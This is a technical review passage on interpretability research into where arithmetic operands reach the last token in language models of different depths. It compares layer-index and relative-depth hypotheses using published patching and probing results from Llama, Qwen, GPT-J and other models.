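Operands might arrive at the same layer in every model, such as layer 15, if preparing them takes a certain number of steps and larger models add their extra layers afterwards. They might instead arrive at the same fraction of the model's depth, such as halfway, if a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers in smaller steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) interprets its general results on Llama and Qwen models as this kind of spreading.

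Suppose operands arrive in layer *i* of a model with N₁ layers. For a model with N₂ layers, a fixed index predicts layer *i* again, while a fixed fraction predicts layer

*j* = (*i* + 1) · N₂ / N₁ − 1

The two predictions therefore differ by (*i* + 1) · (N₂ / N₁ − 1) layers. Starting from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, they are:

| Other model | Layers | Fixed index | Fixed fraction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
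| GPT-2 small | 12 | No such layer | 5 | – |
| GPT-J | 28 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| Llama3-70B | 80 | 15 | 39 | 24 |

Most of the models in the patching studies have 28 or 32 layers, and results from these models can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, whose predictions differ by two layers. Results from two methods applied to GPT-J differ by at least that much, and results for Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B differ by more. A numbering error of one layer would account for half of the gap between the predictions.

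The heads cannot be at layer 15 in every model, because GPT-2 small has only twelve layers. A fixed layer index could still hold for models above some minimum depth. The range of the start-year heads in GPT-2 small includes layer 5, as a fixed fraction of depth predicts, but it covers five of the twelve layers, so a prediction could easily fall within it by chance.

Better tests compare two models from the same developer that differ clearly in their number of layers. Three such pairs have comparable measurements:

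| Shallower model | Deeper model | Measurement | Layer in shallower model | Fixed index predicts | Fixed fraction predicts | Layer in deeper model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (28) | GPT-NeoX-20B (44) | Attention layers with a strong effect | 11–18 | 11–18 | 18–29 | 11–18 |
| LLaMA2-7B (32) | LLaMA2-13B (40) | Operand signal starts to rise | 13 | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| LLaMA2-7B (32) | LLaMA2-13B (40) | Operand signal turns | 18 | 18 | 23 | 18 |
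| LLaMA2-7B (32) | LLaMA2-13B (40) | End of the trend | 28 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Llama3-8B (32) | Llama3-70B (80) | Answer becomes readable | 16 | 16 | 40–42 | 39 |

The measurements are consistent with operands reaching the last token at the same layer number in each model, and with later stages occurring at the same fraction of total depth. But this apparent pattern is based on only a few numbers, and each pair of measurements has weaknesses.

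### Where operands arrive in GPT-NeoX-20B and LLaMA2-13B

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B are unusually well matched. EleutherAI trained both on the same collection of text, both run attention and the MLP in parallel, and both have a single token for every number up to 520. The attention layers with a strong effect have the same indices in both models, even though GPT-NeoX-20B has 16 more layers. Baeumel and colleagues single out the layer with index 13, which is also GPT-J's peak, although their example there exchanges the operator rather than an operand.

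The agreement is less exact than it looks, because Baeumel and colleagues conjecture their range from bar charts, without a numerical threshold, and the range covers both operands and operators. Their prompts also have no solved examples and include only addition and subtraction, unlike those in the GPT-J study.

The comparison with Pythia-6.9B, another EleutherAI model, is also less clear. Its range is layers 9–15, so the range in GPT-NeoX-20B would be layers 9–15 if the layer index stayed fixed, or 13–21 if the fraction of depth did. The reported range of 11–18 is about equally far from both, though this comparison mixes results from two methods.

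Zhang and colleagues repeated the search for key heads and the measurement of operand similarity on LLaMA2-13B, which has 40 layers with 40 heads each, and on Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. They name L16H4 and L18H31 as examples of key heads in the middle layers, just after giving the size of LLaMA2-13B, but don't state which model these heads belong to. Neither is in the top ten for LLaMA2-7B. The two heads would be at relative depths of 0.43 and 0.48 in LLaMA2-13B, or 0.53 and 0.59 in Mistral-7B. Both models have heads numbered 4 and 31, so the labels fit either one, and these two heads can't be used as evidence for either hypothesis.

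The rise and fall of operand similarity at the last token is more useful evidence. Zhang and colleagues give three points for each model, the start of the trend, its turning point and its end:

| Model | Layers | Start | Turning point | End | As shares of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 13 | 18 | 28 | 0.41, 0.56, 0.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 13 | 18 | 35 | 0.33, 0.45, 0.88 |
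| Mistral-7B | 32 | 13 | 20 | 28 | 0.41, 0.63, 0.88 |

(These numbers probably count from 1, so the table divides them directly by the number of layers.)

If these points are accurate, both LLaMA 2 models collect the operands in the same layers. Of the eight extra layers in LLaMA2-13B, seven fall between the turning point and the end point, and one comes after the end point. The larger model would then have more layers for processing the operands after they reach the last token, but no more layers before that.

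The start and turning points describe the shape of averaged curves, and the paper gives no rule for locating them. Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B have the same number of layers, but their turning points are two layers apart. In LLaMA2-13B, the predictions from a fixed layer index and a fixed relative depth differ by only three layers for the start and five for the turning point. The LLaMA 2 pair therefore only weakly favours a fixed index for operand arrival.

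### When the answer becomes readable in Llama3-70B

Llama3-70B has 80 layers, so the two hypotheses give very different predictions for it. For four models, the table shows the layer from which Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer with linear probes, and the model's accuracy on prompts with operands up to 300.

| Model | Layers | Answer readable from layer | Relative depth | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
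|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 16 | 0.53 | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 80 | 39 | 0.50 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 14 | 0.47 | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 28 | 17 | 0.64 | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

In Llama3-8B, the answer becomes readable at layer 16, which has half of the model's layers before it. In the 80-layer model, the same relative depth would be layer 40, or about 42 by the formula above, which counts the layer itself. If the index were fixed, the answer would become readable at layer 16 there too. It actually becomes readable at layer 39, so the layer scales with depth in this family. Meta built both models with the same tokenizer, and both are good at arithmetic, so neither number format nor a large gap in skill can explain the 23-layer difference.

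In Llama3-70B, the answer becomes readable at layer 39, so the operands must have reached the last token by then, but they could have arrived much earlier. This result is consistent with the patterns in both Llama3-8B and LLaMA2-13B. In Llama3-8B, L16H21 delivers the first operand in layer 16, and the answer is readable from the same layer. If Llama3-70B works the same way, its operand heads are around layers 38 and 39. If it instead follows the pattern of LLaMA2-13B, the operands could arrive around layer 16, and the MLPs could take another 20 layers or so to produce a readable answer.

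The layer positions of the heads in Llama3-70B would settle this. Nikankin and colleagues patched every head in that model and show the effects in a heatmap. They report that, among the three additional models, Llama3-70B most resembles Llama3-8B. But they don't name any of its heads or give a range of layers for them, so the published heatmap doesn't provide a layer number to compare with the predictions of 15 and 39.

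Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J fit neither hypothesis. The answer becomes readable at layer 17 in GPT-J, so in Pythia-6.9B it should become readable at layer 17 if the layer index is fixed, or at layer 19 or 20 if the fraction of depth is fixed. It actually becomes readable at layer 14, even though Pythia-6.9B has more layers than GPT-J.

The two models' low accuracy may explain this, because the probes learn only from prompts that a model answers correctly. For Pythia-6.9B, these include very few subtractions and many divisions, which often have the easy answer 0. Difficulty affects read-out layers in GPT-NeoX-20B. Using the logit lens, Baeumel and colleagues found that the right answer to sums below 100 first appeared around layer 26 and became the top token around layers 32–34. For larger sums, it appeared only around layers 35–40. Such shifts could easily produce the three-layer difference between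 Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, but not the 23-layer difference between the Llama models.

### What general studies of depth add

Csordás and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of Llama3-70B with the same number of layers, mostly on examples from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They divided the length of the vector that each attention layer or MLP writes by the length of the residual stream vector it is added to. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model and dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention. Attention in layers 20 to 40 still changes the stream considerably, so operands could arrive well after layer 16. But the measurement covers every kind of information at every token, so it doesn't show that operands arrive that late.

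They also skipped single layers at earlier tokens and measured the change at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, but later tokens may still read from earlier ones in those layers. When layer 50 is skipped, for example, operand information written by the first MLP stays in the residual stream, and a head in layer 51 could still copy it.

Another of their experiments can identify the last layer at which a model uses a token. It replaces the token's entire residual stream at a chosen layer with an average vector, which removes the number and anything computed from it. In an arithmetic example with Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model and had little effect after that. This agrees with the evidence that layer 16 is the last layer in which Llama-3-8B needs attention to the operands. The same test on "226" and "68"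 in Llama3-70B would show whether the model stops needing them near layer 16 or near layer 40.

The broadest support for a fixed fraction comes from a comparison of two independently trained Qwen models with different numbers of layers. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of the shallower model to every layer of the deeper one and measured how well each map predicted the deeper model's residual stream. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. If the deeper model had performed the same computations in the same early layers and used its extra layers for new ones, the best matches would have been between layers with similar indices.

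*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports that models underuse their depth across different sizes, training strategies and task demands. But a good match between whole layers is weak evidence about the positions of a few heads, because the error of a linear map averages over everything in the residual stream. A handful of operand-moving heads could be much earlier or later without changing that error noticeably.

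### Number comparison in six models

A study of attention heads comes closer to the question. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, gave six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". All six preferred the right word, "Yes" or "No", in at least 98% of cases. For patching, the researchers paired each question whose answer is "Yes" with the same question with its numbers swapped, so that the answer becomes "No". They then copied one head's output at the last token from the "Yes" run into the "No" run and calculated

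score = (z_patched − z_no) / (z_yes − z_no)

where z is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". A head with a score of 1 would restore the "Yes" answer completely on its own.

They also used principal component analysis to find the layer at which "Yes" and "No" prompts form separate groups in the last token's residual stream. The layer indices below count from 0, since the paper's list for the 42-layer Gemma model includes layer 41.

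| Model | Layers | Strongest heads | Scores | Groups separate after layer | Relative depth of that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | L17H1, L17H11 | 0.32, 0.28 | 17 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | L24H5, L24H7 | 0.37, 0.20 | 24 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | L22H5 | 0.33 | 22 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | L18H15 | 0.22 | 18 | 0.68 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 32 | L15H4 | 0.23 | 12 | 0.41 |
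| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 42 | L25H8 | 0.08 | 17 (partly) | 0.43 |

The Qwen heads write the outcome of the comparison rather than an operand. Their outputs fall into clear "Yes" and "No" groups, while the residual stream entering their layer does not. A head that only copied an operand such as 1923 wouldn't separate the groups so cleanly, because the same numbers occur in both. When Bhardia and colleagues added a multiple of the separating direction to a head's output, the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" shifted roughly in proportion and often flipped. In Qwen2.5-3B, L24H5 and L24H7 had the highest scores for two-, four- and eight-digit numbers.

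These heads therefore act at a later stage than operand-moving heads, but they allow an unusually good test of the two hypotheses. In most model families, models with more parameters also have more layers. Here the 7B model has 28 layers, fewer than the 3B and 4B models, which makes it possible to separate the effect of parameter count from that of depth.

The position of these heads scales with the number of layers. In Qwen3-1.7B the head is in layer 17. If its layer index were the same in Qwen3-4B, it would be in layer 17 there too, but it is in layer 22, as a fixed fraction of depth predicts. In Qwen2.5-7B the position is layer 18, so a fixed index predicts layer 18 for Qwen2.5-3B and a fixed fraction predicts layer 23. The heads are in layer 24. Within each generation, the relative depths differ by less than 0.02, even though the larger model has more than twice as many parameters. This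 is the most direct evidence that individual heads sit at a fixed fraction of depth, but it comes from only four models and one task.

The earlier heads that the two strongest heads depend on most also sit at similar relative depths, 0.58 in Qwen2.5-3B (L20H12) and 0.57 in Qwen3-1.7B (L15H9). Bhardia and colleagues describe the circuit structure as consistent across all four Qwen models, but their path patching gives weaker support for this in Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the strongest connection between heads changes the score by only 0.02 and 0.06 in those models, compared with 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B. The paper also labels some heads inconsistently, for instance L18H5 in the text and L18H15 in a table, though the layers agree.

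In the Llama and Gemma models, the two groups separate before the layer of the strongest head, so that head probably amplifies an existing signal. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the computation in both models is spread over many heads. The scores support this for Gemma, whose top three heads score 0.08, 0.07 and 0.07. They support it less strongly for Llama, where L15H4 scores 0.23 and the next head 0.09. The top head's lead is larger in Llama than in Qwen2.5-7B, where the top two heads score 0.22 and 0.13.

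The outcome of the comparison is available at a relative depth of about 0.42 in the Llama and Gemma models and between 0.64 and 0.69 in the Qwen models. This gap is several times larger than any difference within the Qwen family. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the outcome appears at the last token three layers before the base model moves its operands for addition. These findings are compatible because both numbers come before the question mark, and the model may compare them there and move only the outcome to the last token.

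### Separating size from other differences

"Size" is too vague a measure here, as the Qwen family shows, because a model can gain parameters through more layers or wider ones. Only a difference in layer count can distinguish the two hypotheses. Llama3-70B is both deeper and wider than Llama3-8B, with 2.5 times the layers and nearly nine times the parameters. Comparisons across families, or across generations such as LLaMA 2 and Llama 3, are also confounded by differences in training and tokenizer.

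Training can change how a model uses its layers even when its architecture stays the same. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports on GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes after further training on a relational reasoning task. Models whose training preserved their general language ability adapted to the task by starting to combine information in earlier layers. Models trained with fewer constraints combined information across more layers overall. Two models of equal depth could therefore move operands in different layers because their training differed.

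Arithmetic skill is harder to control for because it usually improves with size. Baeumel and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX-20B with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers:

| Model | Addition, up to 99 | Addition, up to 520 | Subtraction, up to 99 | Subtraction, up to 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 97% | 79% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-2 XL | 8% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Baeumel and colleagues applied the logit lens twice in every layer, once after attention and once after the MLP. In GPT-NeoX-20B, operands often became the top token after attention but never after an MLP, as one would expect if attention moves the numbers and MLPs process them. In GPT-2 XL, operands appeared at both points, and the predictions at the two points were very similar. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that only models with good arithmetic skills divide the work clearly between attention and MLPs.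 GPT-2 XL has more layers than GPT-NeoX-20B, so having many layers isn't enough to produce this division.

Two models are too few to tell whether skill explains the contrast. GPT-NeoX-20B has about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, was trained on different data, and has a different architecture. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP takes as input the same stream that the logit lens decodes after attention. GPT-NeoX-20B runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so no MLP receives that stream. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the order of the components.

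If the conclusion is right, it affects every comparison in this section, because a model that divides the work poorly may have no well-defined layer at which operands arrive. That would fit the results of the waiting method, where the ranges for GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are wider than Llama-3-8B's and begin six layers earlier. Comparing small, weak models with large, capable ones could then make operands seem to arrive later as size increases, even if the number of layers had no effect.

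Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B would allow a more decisive test because they share a tokenizer and a developer, add reliably and differ greatly in depth. Mamidanna and colleagues' method could restrict the last token of Llama3-70B to reading the operands only in layers 15 and 16, and then only in the layers at the equivalent relative depth, roughly 38 to 42. If operands arrive at a fixed layer index, the model should keep most of its correct answers under the early restriction and lose them under the late one, because the waiting period would erase what the early heads had moved. If operands arrive at a fixed fraction of the model's depth, the results should be reversed.
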